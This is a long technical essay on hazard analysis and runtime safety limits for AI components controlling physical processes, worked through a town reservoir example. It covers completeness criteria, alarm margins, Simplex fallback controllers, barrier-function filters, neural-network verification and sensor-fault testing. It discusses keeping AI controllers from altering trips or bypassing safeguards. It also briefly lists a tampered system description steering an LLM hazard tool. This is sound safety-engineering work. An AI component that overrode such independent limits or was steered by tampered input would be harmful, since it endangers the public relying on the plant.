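A team answering the Cognito worksheet's question about what happens if the AI fails completely would miss the first two scenarios, because the component keeps running in both. The team would plan for manual pumping. In the burst scenario, a component stuck on its usual night schedule would have exposed the leak more than five hours sooner. The question does lead to part of the third scenario, but the team would probably write "low-level alarm alerts the operator" in the safeguards box and move on without checking the number.

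### Checking the requirements for gaps

Another way to find scenarios is to read the software's requirements and look for situations they leave out. Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues (1991) drew up criteria for this in *Software requirements analysis for real-time process-control systems*. *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems* (Leveson, 2000) describes how later work expanded the list from 26 criteria to about 60. Engineers have used the criteria as checklists for radar systems and for the Japanese module of a space station.

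The central rule is that "C₁ or C₂ or … or Cₙ" must be true whatever happens, where each C is the condition that triggers one requirement. A requirement for readings above 5 therefore needs a companion for readings of 5 or less, and another for no reading at all. Jaffe and Leveson (1989), in *Completeness, robustness, and safety in real-time software requirements specification*, an earlier version of the work, point out that two requirements could satisfy this rule and still be useless. The rule becomes powerful only when engineers write down their assumptions about values and timing, because they must then specify what happens when each assumption is false.

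| Gap | What the requirements must settle | A case that Jaffe and Leveson report |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-range input | What the software does with a value it considers impossible | A computer discarded extreme ozone readings as errors, and the hole over the South Pole went undetected for six years |
| Stale data | How old a reading or command may be | A bomber's weapons bay door closed hours after someone pressed the switch, when staff removed a mechanical lock |
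| Overload | What happens when input arrives faster than the software can handle it | An Australian bank's cash machines paid out whether or not the account held the money |
| Startup | What the software assumes about the time it was off | A computer went on counting pump revolutions from where it had stopped, and overfilled a chemical reactor |
| No visible effect | What change each command should produce, and by when | A thermometer stuck at zero kept a furnace at full power for four hours, until it burned out |

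Jaffe and Leveson list five ways software can respond to overload. It can warn someone, signal the sources to slow down, block some inputs, continue with lower accuracy or speed, or drop some functions. They prefer a predictable loss of performance to a random one. They also require a minimum delay before the software returns to normal, because if it returns as soon as the load falls, the next message may push it back into overload and it will keep switching between the two states. Similarly, a pump scheduler that has entered its fallback state because of bad readings should wait for a period of good readings before it resumes control.

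The furnace case applies directly to the reservoir. If the pumps deliver 600 m³ an hour and the town uses 300, the level should rise by 0.6 m in an hour. If the reading has not moved, something is wrong. This check would catch a stuck sensor but not the slow drift in the second scenario, because a sensor that is a metre out still shows a rise of 0.6 m.

Engineers can apply the criteria to the conventional software around a learned model, but much less easily to the model itself. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, explains why. If engineers could specify the right output for every input, they could probably write ordinary software and would not need AI. Without that specification, they cannot list every way the model could fail. Leveson considers absolute completeness unattainable for most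 specifications, and aims for one complete enough to rule out the behaviour people want to avoid.

An incomplete list can also do harm. Leveson describes experiments in which people solved problems better with no description than with an incomplete one. In one experiment with fault trees (diagrams of how failures combine to cause an accident), even experts failed to think of causes that the researcher had deliberately left out. A file of three reservoir scenarios could have the same effect on the next engineer who reads it. One precaution is to have that engineer write down their own scenarios before opening the file.

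### What comparisons and language-model trials have found

Researchers have tried these methods on learned components, but there is little evidence on which works best. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) reports three FMEAs and three STPAs of a text-to-image system, each with a different scope. Each analysis took the lead author 10 to 12 hours, with three co-authors commenting on drafts. At that rate, an operator with 40 AI components would need 400 to 480 hours to analyse each one once. The same person led all six analyses and could carry ideas from one to the next, which weakens the comparison between methods. *Beyond the ML Model* also warns that results can differ drastically with the scope, so two teams might disagree because they chose different scopes, whatever method they used.

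Researchers differ on whether they prefer HAZOP or STPA. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) calls HAZOP easier to conduct and clearer to communicate than STPA. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) calls STPA "arguably more effective" for complex systems of this kind. Each paper presents a new variant of the method it favours. The two judgements are compatible, since a method can be easier to use and still find less. For a small water company, ease of use may decide the choice, because an STPA offers no protection unless the company finishes it.

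Several groups have tried using language models to reduce the labour involved. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, built free software in which language models carry out steps of the analysis. They tested it on STPA models that engineers and researchers had built for real systems, and reported high accuracy. Language models have improved a lot since March 2025, so newer ones would probably do better. But agreement with an expert's analysis is a limited test, because a language model isn't marked down for missing a hazard that the expert also missed.

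*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) turns STPA on the tool itself. The researchers built a hazard-analysis tool around a language model, then treated the model, the software that validates its output, the voting mechanism, the export step and the engineer on call as controllers. The hazards they found include:

- a call to the model that nobody logs
- two parts of one analysis that come from different model versions without any notice
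- governing rules that change between runs
- a report that goes out by email with validation errors unresolved
- a tampered system description that steers the result

None of these would lower an accuracy score, but each could leave an operator with a signed scenario whose origin nobody can trace. Operators most need to know how many hazards a team misses with such a tool and without it. A fair trial would give two groups of engineers the same plant with some known weaknesses, such as the shared sensor, and let only one group use the language model. Until such results exist, it is safer for engineers to finish their own list before using the model to look for omissions.

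### One component or the whole system

Gogia wants a worst-case statement for each component. Adelard recommends considering the entire system, including its people and its development process, before focusing the hazard analysis on the AI component. It gives two main reasons. First, engineers cannot trace how a faulty input passes through a learned model to the output, so an analysis confined to the model is limited in what it can establish. Second, a model is most likely to behave unexpectedly on inputs that its training data covered poorly, including those it receives when something else in the plant has failed.

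Dangerous scenarios can also arise from interactions between components. Suppose the water company adds a second AI component that cuts electricity costs by holding the pumps off when power is expensive, for at most 90 minutes at a time. The scheduler never plans for a level below 2.0 m. Each rule looks safe on its own, so two separate analyses could approve both components. But if the scheduler lets the level fall to 2.0 m just before the morning peak, and the other component then holds the pumps off for 90 minutes while the town draws 500 m³ an hour, the level falls to 0.5 m. A drawing of the control structure shows two controllers sending commands to the same pumps, which should prompt someone to ask which one takes priority.

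Energy Systems Catapult's *AI risks for energy networks* raises the same concern about power. Algorithms with conflicting objectives could set up oscillations, and an error in one could start a reinforcing loop that ends in a wide failure. The report rests on interviews and desk research, so it establishes that people in the industry consider this plausible, not that it has happened. Gazos, Kahn and colleagues (2025), in *Organising AI for safety*, studied proposals for AI in microgrids, which are small local grids that can disconnect from the main one. They also worked from published research, since AI in microgrids is mostly still experimental. They criticise existing AI principles for treating AI systems in isolation and suggest five things to examine in the whole system:

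- whether its parts interact in simple or complex ways
- how tightly one event follows another
- whether control is central or dispersed
- how fast conditions change
- how well the controllers can adapt

The reasons for starting with the component are mostly practical. The operator can put one engineer in charge of it, the vendor can answer questions about it, and the work has an end, whereas a whole-system study can expand to include the electricity market and the weather. An FMEA of a particular level sensor would also cover how that sensor ages, which a drawing of the control structure does not show.

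Adelard suggests combining methods, first modelling the system from several viewpoints, including control relationships, human tasks and the supply chain, and then applying guide words to the parts and data flows, as in a HAZOP. That order seems right for the reservoir. Examining the control structure for an hour reveals the shared sensor and the competing controllers, and shows which parts need a detailed FMEA. Gogia's statement for each component is then better written at the end of the analysis than at the start.

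### Which cases to admit

Any of these methods can produce more scenarios than an operator has the resources to prevent. The disaster sociologist Lee Clarke argues that organisations should consider the worst that is possible as well as what is probable, because events that planners dismissed as too unlikely do happen. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein replies that people who picture a vivid disaster tend to neglect how improbable it is, and that precautions have their own costs and dangers. The security expert Bruce Schneier objects that people who focus on the worst case consider only one side of the balance between costs and benefits, and can justify almost any restriction that way.

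The critics are right that spending decisions depend on how likely a scenario is, which imagining it in more detail can't establish. Suppose an overflow at the reservoir would cost €20,000 and a float switch costs €500 a year. If an overflow is likely once in 20 years, the expected loss is €1,000 a year and the switch is worth buying. If it is likely once in 200 years, the expected loss is €100 a year and the switch isn't worth buying.

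Their argument is weaker when the harm is very large and the protection is cheap. If the reservoir ran dry during a major fire, the loss might be €10 million. At one chance in 2,000 a year, the expected annual loss is €5,000, ten times the cost of a €500 low-level switch. The switch would still break even if the engineer had overestimated the probability tenfold. The operator can therefore decide without a precise probability, which is rarely available for learned components. Adelard warns that the confidence value many models attach to their output is at best an approximation, and that engineers should not treat it as a probability or use it in reliability calculations.

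In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) reach a similar position after surveying nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five fields combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for the rest. Touzet and colleagues argue that scenarios need estimates to support real trade-offs, and that estimates alone give an incomplete picture of risk.

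This suggests using probability late in the process. An analyst should admit a scenario if there is a physically possible path from a cause to a serious harm and the AI component affects that path. A meteorite that destroys the reservoir fails the second test because no pump schedule would change the outcome. The burst main passes both. Jaffe and Leveson apply the same principle to overload, arguing that the requirements must state what the software will do in that case, however improbable it is. Writing that requirement takes very little effort. The probability estimate becomes useful afterwards, when the operator has to decide whether to respond with a line in a procedure, a float switch or a second reservoir.

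## Setting limits and proving that they hold

Once an operator decides to guard against a scenario, someone has to choose the number at which an alarm sounds or a pump stops. The boundary itself is often easy to find. The town's reservoir overflows at 5.0 m because its wall ends there. But an alarm at 5.0 m would come too late, so the operator needs a margin below the wall, and its size follows from a short rule:

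*margin ≥ fastest possible rate of change × response time + sensor error*

The level rises fastest when the pumps deliver 600 m³ an hour and the town uses only 100. The surplus of 500 m³ spreads over 500 m², so the level climbs 1 m an hour, or 0.67 m in the 40 minutes the operator needs. With a perfect sensor, the highest safe alarm level would be 4.33 m. An alarm at 4.2 m leaves 0.13 m for sensor error. If the sensor reads 20 cm low, the reservoir overflows before the operator's action takes effect.

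"Fastest possible" means the fastest that the pumps and pipes allow, regardless of how the AI component usually runs them. The margin is there in case the component runs the pumps at full power at night, even if it has never done so before.

The same rule sets the low alarm, which has to protect the emergency reserve below 1.0 m.

| Case | Change in level | Movement in 40 minutes | Latest alarm point, before sensor error |
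|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps at full power, town uses 100 m³/h | rises 1 m/h | 0.67 m | 4.33 m |
| Pumps off, town uses 500 m³/h | falls 1 m/h | 0.67 m | 1.67 m |
| Pumps off, burst main takes total outflow to 1,000 m³/h | falls 2 m/h | 1.33 m | 2.33 m |

The low alarm at 1.8 m in the written scenarios is high enough for ordinary demand but not for the large burst in the bottom row. That burst would bring the level down to the reserve in 24 minutes and to 0.47 m by the time the operator's action took effect. To allow for it, the alarm must be set at 2.33 m or higher. But the component lets the level drop to 2.0 m in normal operation, so the alarm would sound on ordinary days and staff would learn to ignore it. The component's own floor therefore has to rise to about 2.5 m, including an allowance for sensor error.

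### One alarm, two causes

Even a well-placed alarm indicates only that the water is low, so the operator still has to work out whether the cause is high demand, which requires pumping, or a burst, which requires closing valves. If the operator pumps during the large burst, the pumps add 600 m³ an hour while 1,000 m³ flows out, so the level keeps falling at 0.8 m an hour. Closing valves during a heatwave cuts off customers who need water.

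The two responses may also take different amounts of time. Suppose the operator can start the pumps within 40 minutes, but a crew needs 90 minutes to reach the valves. The level falls 1.33 m before the pumps start and another 0.67 m before the valves close. The alarm would have to sound at 3.0 m, in the middle of the component's working range. No alarm setting solves that problem well, so the operator would do better to buy a valve that staff can close from the control room.

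How fast the level falls helps to separate the causes. With the pumps off, normal demand cannot lower the level by more than 1 m an hour, or 5 cm in three minutes. A fall of 10 cm in three minutes means water is leaving faster than the town normally uses it, even if the sensor reads a metre low. But the check would miss the smaller burst in the written scenario, because it looked like normal demand.

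### Clamps, rate limits and trips

An *output clamp*, such as the cap of 200 m³ an hour on night pumping, keeps a command within a fixed range, whatever the model computes. The cap limits the flow but not the level, which depends on everything that has flowed in and out. If the town is using 100 m³ an hour, pumping at the cap still raises the level by 0.2 m an hour, and a reservoir that starts at 4.0 m overflows after five hours.

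Power grids have the same problem. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, point out that an operator can clamp generator setpoints but not the voltages and line flows across the grid, which depend on all the settings and loads together. The voltages and flows therefore need stronger guarantees.

A *rate limit* restricts how quickly a command may change. This gives people time to notice an odd command, but it also delays correct ones. Suppose the pumps may speed up by only 10 m³ an hour each minute. Starting from rest while the town draws 500 m³ an hour, they need 50 minutes to match demand, and the level falls another 0.42 m while they do. A rate limit should therefore apply to the AI component's commands but not to those from the operator or the protective equipment.

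A *trip* is an automatic action, such as cutting power to the pumps, that occurs when a quantity crosses a limit. A *latching* trip stays in force until a person resets it. Without the latch, the pumps would restart as soon as the level dropped, and a component with a false reading would repeatedly fill the reservoir to the trip point. The latch also requires someone to come and check the system. They must do so promptly, because if the pumps stop at 4.6 m and the town draws 500 m³ an hour, the level reaches the emergency reserve after 3.6 hours.

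Alarms and trips also need to be far enough apart for the operator to act between them. At the fastest rise, the level goes from the 4.2 m alarm to the float switch at 4.6 m in 24 minutes, so the switch stops the pumps before the operator can. For the operator to act first, the alarm would have to sound at 3.93 m, which is inside the component's working range. Raising the switch to 4.9 m allows an alarm as high as 4.23 m. If the pumps stop within a minute of the switch operating, the level rises less than 2 cm further, so the higher position still protects the wall.

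### Limits that do not share the sensor

These limits behave very differently when a sensor is wrong, even though they look similar in a list of safeguards. In the drifting-sensor scenario, the sensor reads only 3.9 m when the water reaches the top of the wall.

| Limit | What it relies on | What happens with that sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Software rule that stops the pumps at 4.0 m | The level sensor | It never acts |
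| High-level alarm at 4.2 m | The level sensor | It stays silent |
| Night cap of 200 m³/h on pumping | The pump controller | It holds, but the level can still rise |
| Float switch at 4.6 m | Its own float and wiring | It stops the pumps |
| Overflow pipe sized for 600 m³/h | Gravity | It carries the excess away |

A range check would not help either, because it rejects only impossible values and 3.9 m is a normal reading. Drift detection methods may eventually find the error, but an independent limit works even if they do not.

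A limit's independence from the AI component depends on more than its sensor, so the engineer has to trace each limit from measurement to motor and look for anything it shares with the component. If a float switch sends its signal through the computer running the component, the signal is lost when that computer freezes. Two sensors from the same batch may age in the same way, and a technician who misreads the instructions can miscalibrate both.

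The component must also be unable to change the limit. Koelemij argues that AI and optimisation systems should have no permission to alter shutdown logic or trip settings, or to suppress or bypass safeguards. He bases this on a process safety principle that long predates AI: a controller should not be its own last line of protection, because any controller can receive bad data or respond too slowly. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), the technical report that sorts AI by how well existing standards can assess it, also covers the use of non-AI safety functions for equipment that AI controls. It has sections on switching mechanisms and on supervisors that keep a system within safe limits.

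An independent limit must also trigger a safe action, and stopping is not always safe. When the reservoir is nearly full, the safe action is to stop the pumps, but stopping them when it is nearly empty is dangerous. A data centre that switches off its cooling may overheat within minutes, and an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. In such cases the fallback state has to be another way of running the process.

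### A simple controller in reserve

In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller that nobody can fully verify, such as a neural network, runs the process most of the time. A simpler controller with proven behaviour serves as a backup. In each control period, a decision module checks the complex controller's command and switches to the simpler controller if that command could lead to an unsafe state.

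The decision module must switch to the simple controller before the complex controller can take the system out of the recoverable region. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the simple controller, starting there, can keep the system within its limits from then on. A car one metre from a wall at 100 km/h is still in a safe state, strictly speaking, because it has not crashed, but the state is not recoverable because no braking can stop the car in time.

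For the reservoir, the simple controller might run the pumps at full power below 2.5 m and stop them above 3.5 m. This rule can recover from almost any level between 1.0 and 5.0 m if the town never draws more than 500 m³ an hour. It cannot recover from any level if a burst raises the outflow to 1,000 m³ an hour, because the pumps at full power still leave a shortfall of 400 m³ an hour. A fallback that handles such a burst needs control of a valve. Working out the recoverable region on paper can reveal this need before a burst happens.

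*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) tested the arrangement in a detailed simulation of a small power grid with solar panels. A neural network with four hidden layers of 128 neurons controlled the voltage from the panels, which had to stay within 3% of 480 volts, and a conventional controller served as the backup. The decision module narrowed the permitted range on each side by the fastest possible rate of change multiplied by the control period. This is the margin rule with a response time of 3.2 milliseconds and no term for sensor error.

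In a test of the switch, a controller that kept raising the voltage replaced the network. Over 100 runs, the decision module took over at an average of 492.1 volts, about three control periods (9 milliseconds) before the voltage would have crossed the 494.4-volt limit. A search for inputs that would lead the network into an unsafe command succeeded in at most 0.008% of attempts, and the module switched in time.

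The proof behind the switch relies on a set of equations for the grid and on the measured state being the true one. Damare and colleagues compared the equations with the detailed simulator and found that voltages differed by at most 0.21%, though the difference may be larger on a real grid. Timing was a bigger problem because their network ran on a computer away from the campus. A round trip took 4.34 milliseconds, so every command arrived one control period late. An operator whose AI component runs in a distant data centre has to include the round-trip delay in the response time.

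Proving the simple reserve controller safe in advance can also be difficult. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks while the system runs, so the reserve controller can be a neural network. In one of the paper's case studies, groups of simulated F-16 aircraft avoided collisions even though the controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands.

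### Slowing down near the boundary

Simplex replaces one controller with another. A barrier function can instead correct individual commands. Engineers choose a function h that is positive while the system is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the condition that keeps the system safe, which amounts to

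dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The system may approach the boundary, but more slowly the closer it gets, and at the boundary it may not approach at all.

For overflow, h can be 5.0 minus the level in metres. With α set to 1 per hour, the level may rise by at most 1 m an hour at 4.0 m, 0.5 m an hour at 4.5 m, and 0.1 m an hour at 4.9 m. If the town is using 100 m³ an hour, the pumps may deliver at most 600, 350 and 150 m³ an hour respectively. A safety filter lets the AI component's command through if it meets the condition and otherwise reduces it to the nearest command that does.

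Before relying on the filter, an engineer has to prove that a permitted command always exists. Li and colleagues show that for many systems it is enough to check the extreme commands, which at the reservoir are pumps off and pumps at full power. To protect the emergency reserve, h becomes the level minus 1.0 m. At 1.0 m, the level must not fall further, so the pumps must at least match the outflow. The proof therefore works for any outflow up to 600 m³ an hour and fails above that. Proofs of this kind can cover disturbances, but only up to a stated size. The engineer should write the assumption "total outflow never exceeds 600 m³ an hour" next to the result, because a burst pipe can make that assumption false.

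*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reviews such filters and lists their practical weaknesses. Conflicting limits may leave no permitted command, and for some systems the calculation may not finish in time. Near the boundary, small fluctuations can turn the filter on and off rapidly, which wears out equipment. Finding a valid barrier function for a complicated system is still an open problem.

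A drifting sensor also defeats the filter. When the true level is 5.0 m and the reading is 3.9 m, the filter allows a rise of 1.1 m an hour. The pumps can't raise the level that fast, so the filter never intervenes.

### Bounding what a network can output

The guarantees so far have come from equipment around the AI component. Neural-network verification analyses the model itself. It calculates limits that the model's output cannot exceed for any input in a given set, whereas a test checks the output for only one input.

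Li and colleagues illustrate the structure with a small function, ReLU(2x − 1) + 3, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If x can be anything from 0 to 1, then 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, and ReLU turns that into a number between 0 and 1. Adding 3 puts the output between 3 and 4 for all of the infinitely many possible inputs.

In a large network, the calculated bounds become too wide because small overestimates add up from layer to layer. The tool α,β-CROWN encloses each curved or bent function between two straight lines, which keeps track of how the output depends on the input. If the bounds are still too wide, the tool splits the set of inputs into smaller pieces and bounds each one separately. It can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. It ends with a proof that the required limit holds, an input that breaks the limit, or no answer because time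 ran out.

At the reservoir, an engineer could use this to check whether the component would command pumping at any flow reading or time of day when the level reading is above 4.0 m. If the tool finds such a case, the engineer can add it to the file as a new scenario.

### Recent results for grids and controllers

Verification tools compete every year on a common set of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for several networks that resemble parts of operational systems. One group of networks predicts generator settings and the resulting flows on a power grid, and the tools had to determine whether the predictions could break physical limits by more than a set tolerance. One tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 68 of the 69 grid problems. Giraud and colleagues used the same tool on their own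 grid networks. In the table, a bus is a connection point on the grid, and 0.1 per unit is 10% of the nominal voltage.

| Model | Size | Result | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid predictions (Ladner and colleagues) | 4,000 to 680,000 parameters | 62 problems proved safe, 6 refuted, 1 unsettled | 6 hours at most for the whole set |
| Safety certificates for control tasks (Ladner and colleagues) | 1,000 to 4,000 parameters | 6 proved, 6 refuted | 6 hours at most for the whole set |
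| Stability of a drone controller (Ladner and colleagues) | 275 parameters | 68 proved, 12 refuted | 6 hours at most for the whole set |
| 57-bus grid (Giraud and colleagues) | 3 hidden layers of 100 neurons | No line over its limit; voltage at most 0.13 per unit outside its limits | 100 seconds per search |
| 793-bus grid (Giraud and colleagues) | 3 hidden layers of 250 neurons | Voltage at most 0.35 per unit outside its limits | 300 seconds per search |

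The grid problems in the competition cover small changes around load patterns that already have a workable solution. Their designers also chose changes and limits for which a simple search finds no violation. The share of refuted problems therefore does not indicate how often such networks break limits in practice.

Giraud and colleagues covered a much wider set, in which every load could vary between 60% and 100% of its nominal value. Their networks replace a slow calculation that finds the cheapest way to run the generators within the grid's limits. A verifier only checks whether a given limit on the violation holds, so they ran it repeatedly, each time halving the range in which the worst violation could lie. If the verifier ran out of time on a check, they kept the last limit it had proved.

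For the 793-bus grid, the worst voltage violation among 5,000 test cases was 0.05 per unit, and the proved ceiling was 0.35, so the true worst case lies between the two. Testing alone could therefore understate it by up to a factor of seven. But the ceiling may also be far too high. For a neural network with ordinary training it was 53 per unit, or 53 times the nominal voltage, mainly a reflection of the tool's failure to find a tight bound in the time allowed. Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that even a violation of 0.35 would be too large for widespread use.

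They also found that a network's design determines what can be proved about it. One design predicts only the generator settings and leaves the rest to a conventional solver. The tool could not trace its bounds through the solver's repeated calculations, so it could certify limits at the generators but not on the lines between them. An operator who wants proofs should therefore ask for them before choosing a model.

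### What the proofs take for granted

A verified network is guaranteed to be safe only for the inputs its proof covers. The controller specification in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) guarantees a safe output if both inputs lie between −3.25 and 3.25, so an input of 3.3 is not covered. A plant can check each input before it reaches the network and move to the fallback state if one is outside the range.

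A false reading inside the range is more dangerous. Suppose an engineer proves that the pumps always stop at readings above 4.0 m. The drifting sensor never gives such a reading, so the reservoir overflows even though the proof is correct. The engineer can account for sensor error in the proof by requiring safe behaviour for every reading within, say, 0.13 m of the true level. That covers an error of 0.1 m but not one of 1.1 m, so the float switch is still necessary.

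A proof about a single output also does not show that the system stays safe over many hours. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug delivery system, notes that tools which verify a network in isolation cannot establish that the whole control loop stays safe over time. Each pump command might be harmless for ten minutes while the drug level gradually approaches its limit. One remedy, used by Li and colleagues, is to combine the network, the plant equations and a barrier function into a single expression and verify it. Another is to prove first which commands keep the plant safe in each state, and then verify that the network issues only those commands. Both methods depend on the plant equations being correct.

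The tools can be wrong. On the competition's main problems, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 cases and gave one incorrect answer, on a set in which its own team had planted hard-to-find counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. For an important limit, running two different tools is an easy precaution. The organisers want each tool to eventually produce a proof that other software can check.

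Rounding causes a smaller problem. Many verification methods are based on exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and two machines may round differently. Ladner and colleagues fixed the software version for the competition and treated differences of up to 0.0001 separately. In a plant, the engineer can allow for rounding by proving a slightly stricter limit than the plant requires.

Finally, a proof, like a written scenario, applies to one version of the model and must be redone when the vendor updates the model. A Simplex switch or a float switch avoids this problem because neither relies on what the network has learned.

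### The cost of caution

Strict limits reduce performance every day, while the accident they guard against may never happen. Raising the reservoir's minimum level from 2.0 to 2.5 m reduces the water the component can work with from 1,000 to 750 m³, so the operator loses a quarter of the storage that allows pumping when electricity is cheap. Jäger and colleagues describe the same problem with Simplex, where the decision module switches too early and leaves the better controller unused if engineers underestimate the recoverable region. In Damare and colleagues' simplest setup, the neural network brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 milliseconds and the conventional controller took 102.3, so each unnecessary switch loses some performance.

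Reducing the response time is often the best answer. If an automatic valve could isolate the large burst within five minutes, the level would fall only 0.17 m. The valve could act at about 1.3 m, including the allowance for sensor error, and the component could keep its 2.0 m floor. But a valve that closes by mistake cuts off customers, so it needs a way to tell a burst from high demand, such as checking how fast the level is falling.

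Jäger and colleagues try to make the limits less strict. They calculate recoverable regions for many conditions in advance, and the decision module selects the one that fits the present situation. The module can also choose among several reserve controllers. On a delivery robot, a decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, which was under 10% of the control period. The method works well when conditions change slowly or visibly. It would not lower the reservoir's burst alarm, because a main can burst at any moment and the level must already be high enough when it does.

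Another reply is to let the AI component resume control sooner. In the traditional Simplex design, the simple controller stays in charge permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a way to switch back and retrain the network on the mistake that caused the switch. Damare and colleagues return control only when the system is likely to stay within its limits for several control periods, which prevents rapid switching. At a reservoir, a wrong reading may have caused the switch, so a person should probably check the sensor first. Automatic return is much better suited to a voltage controller that makes hundreds of decisions a second.

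Engineers can also train a network so that its limits are easier to prove. Giraud and colleagues penalised the worst case during training, which cut the upper bound on voltage violations on the 793-bus grid from 53 to 0.35 per unit. Training took 28 hours instead of 20, and the cost of running the generators stayed about as close to the optimum as before. On the 300-bus grid, that cost moved further from the optimum, with the measure of closeness falling from 97.8% to 95.8%.

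A proof can also be less conservative if it covers only the conditions the system is about to meet. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) does this for a simulated satellite rendezvous, checking the safety certificate over a predicted region while the system runs. The check gives no protection if it finishes late, so a satellite or grid controller needs a safe command ready in case it overruns. Timing matters less for a reservoir, where a five-minute calculation would use up only 8 cm of margin even at the fastest normal rise.

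## Experiments with shifted telemetry and misread demand

Written scenarios and proofs rest on assumptions about how sensors fail and how people use water. Experiments can check some of those assumptions. An engineer gives the AI component a false reading or an unusual demand, then records what it commands, when an alarm sounds and how close the process comes to its boundary.

### Where to run the experiment

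Replay is the method that requires the fewest resources. An engineer takes recorded data, alters it if necessary, and feeds it to the component as if it were live. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, did this with machine-learning software that forecasts hotel temperatures and chooses positions for the chilled-water valves. They ran eighteen months of one hotel's data through the same code that handles live readings. In another replay, the valve controller worked through sixty days of data in two and a half days.

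In replay, the recorded process cannot respond to the component's actions. If a pump scheduler issues a command to pump twice as much water as the operator did that night, the recorded level stays the same. Replay is therefore a good test of a forecast or an alarm, but it shows only the commands a controller would have issued.

A simulator reacts to a controller's actions, but it may react wrongly. Ali and colleagues first trained their controller in a simulator that looked up similar moments in the building's records. In those records the valves were open when rooms were hot, because the old controller had opened them in response to the heat. The simulator reproduced that association and often left out the cooling that an open valve causes. On 26 of 45 units, valve opening and energy use moved in opposite directions. The researchers added physical rules to correct this, and later abandoned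 the simulator. An engineer should therefore test a simulator before using it to test anything else. For example, with the town's pumps at 600 m³ an hour and demand at 100 m³ an hour, the simulated water level must rise by 1 m an hour.

In a *hardware-in-the-loop* test, real controllers run a simulated process, so the test includes the timing and signal conversion of the actual equipment. Some laboratories go further and build a small plant. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) describes three widely used installations. SWaT purifies five gallons of water a minute in six stages. WADI is a small distribution network with booster pumps and elevated reservoirs. HAI combines hardware with a simulation of power generation and water treatment. Most researchers work with recordings from these sites. The SWaT recording covers seven days of normal operation and four days in which the laboratory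 launched 36 attacks on the process, according to *PhaseNet++* (2026).

The last step before giving a component control is *shadow running*, in which the component receives live data and the software logs its outputs without using them. Ali and colleagues have had their controller in shadow on 104 hotel units since September 2026. The live data soon differed from the exported records. In one type of unit, fans that the records had shown as always on were off in 23% of the live readings. On units unlike those in its training data, the controller's outputs swung between extremes. No guest was affected, because the conventional controller was still moving the valves.

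Shadow running shares a weakness with replay. The level a shadow scheduler reads each hour results from pumping it did not control, so its own mistakes never accumulate. Ali and colleagues therefore claim only that their controller is fit for a trial in which it takes control, and they leave comfort and energy savings to be tested in that trial. Their sequence resembles the staged testing that CISA and its partners recommend.

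### Four changes that can look alike

"Bad sensor data" is too vague a label for a test, because several changes can produce the same odd reading but require different responses.

| Change | How to inject it at the reservoir | How to recognise it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor drift | Lower the reading by a further 1 cm each day | The reading slowly departs from the painted gauge | Clean or recalibrate the sensor |
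| Changed scaling | Multiply every reading by 5/6 | The error grows with the water level | Correct the range setting |
| Missing or late data | Delete or delay readings | The time stamps have gaps or are old | Move to the fallback state |
| Real change in the process | Double the town's demand at night | The reading matches the gauge but the forecast is wrong | Retrain the model or restrict its use |

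The factor of 5/6 reproduces the range mistake from the pressure-sensor example, in which the new sensor covers 0 to 6 m but the software is still set for 0 to 5 m. At a true level of 1.2 m the reading is 1.0 m, and the 20 cm error might pass for a rough measurement. At 5.0 m, where the water reaches the top of the wall, the reading is 4.17 m, so the high-level alarm at 4.2 m does not sound. A tester who checks the sensor only when the reservoir is low could miss this, so the check needs at least two levels.

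For missing data, the length of each gap matters more than the total. If the component loses a fifth of its readings over four hours, there may be many short gaps or one 48-minute gap. At the fastest normal rate, the level moves 8 cm in five minutes and 80 cm in 48 minutes. Deleting readings at random mostly produces short gaps, so a tester should also cut the connection for an hour.

A model can fail when the process changes, even if its sensors are working perfectly. *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an experiment with a controller trained on about one month of winter data. On 11 March the weather was much warmer than anything in that data. The room temperature rose above its setpoint in the afternoon, and the controller shut off the cooling. Retraining on more varied data is sensible in that case. But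 if a sensor is drifting, retraining would teach the model that the false readings are normal, so staff need to check the sensor against an independent source before they retrain.

### A detector for slow drift

In its 2025 review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, traces most of its market-price anomalies to erroneous input data and acknowledges that some could go undetected for over six months.

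The *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, detector adds up errors that are individually too small to act on:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + error − k)

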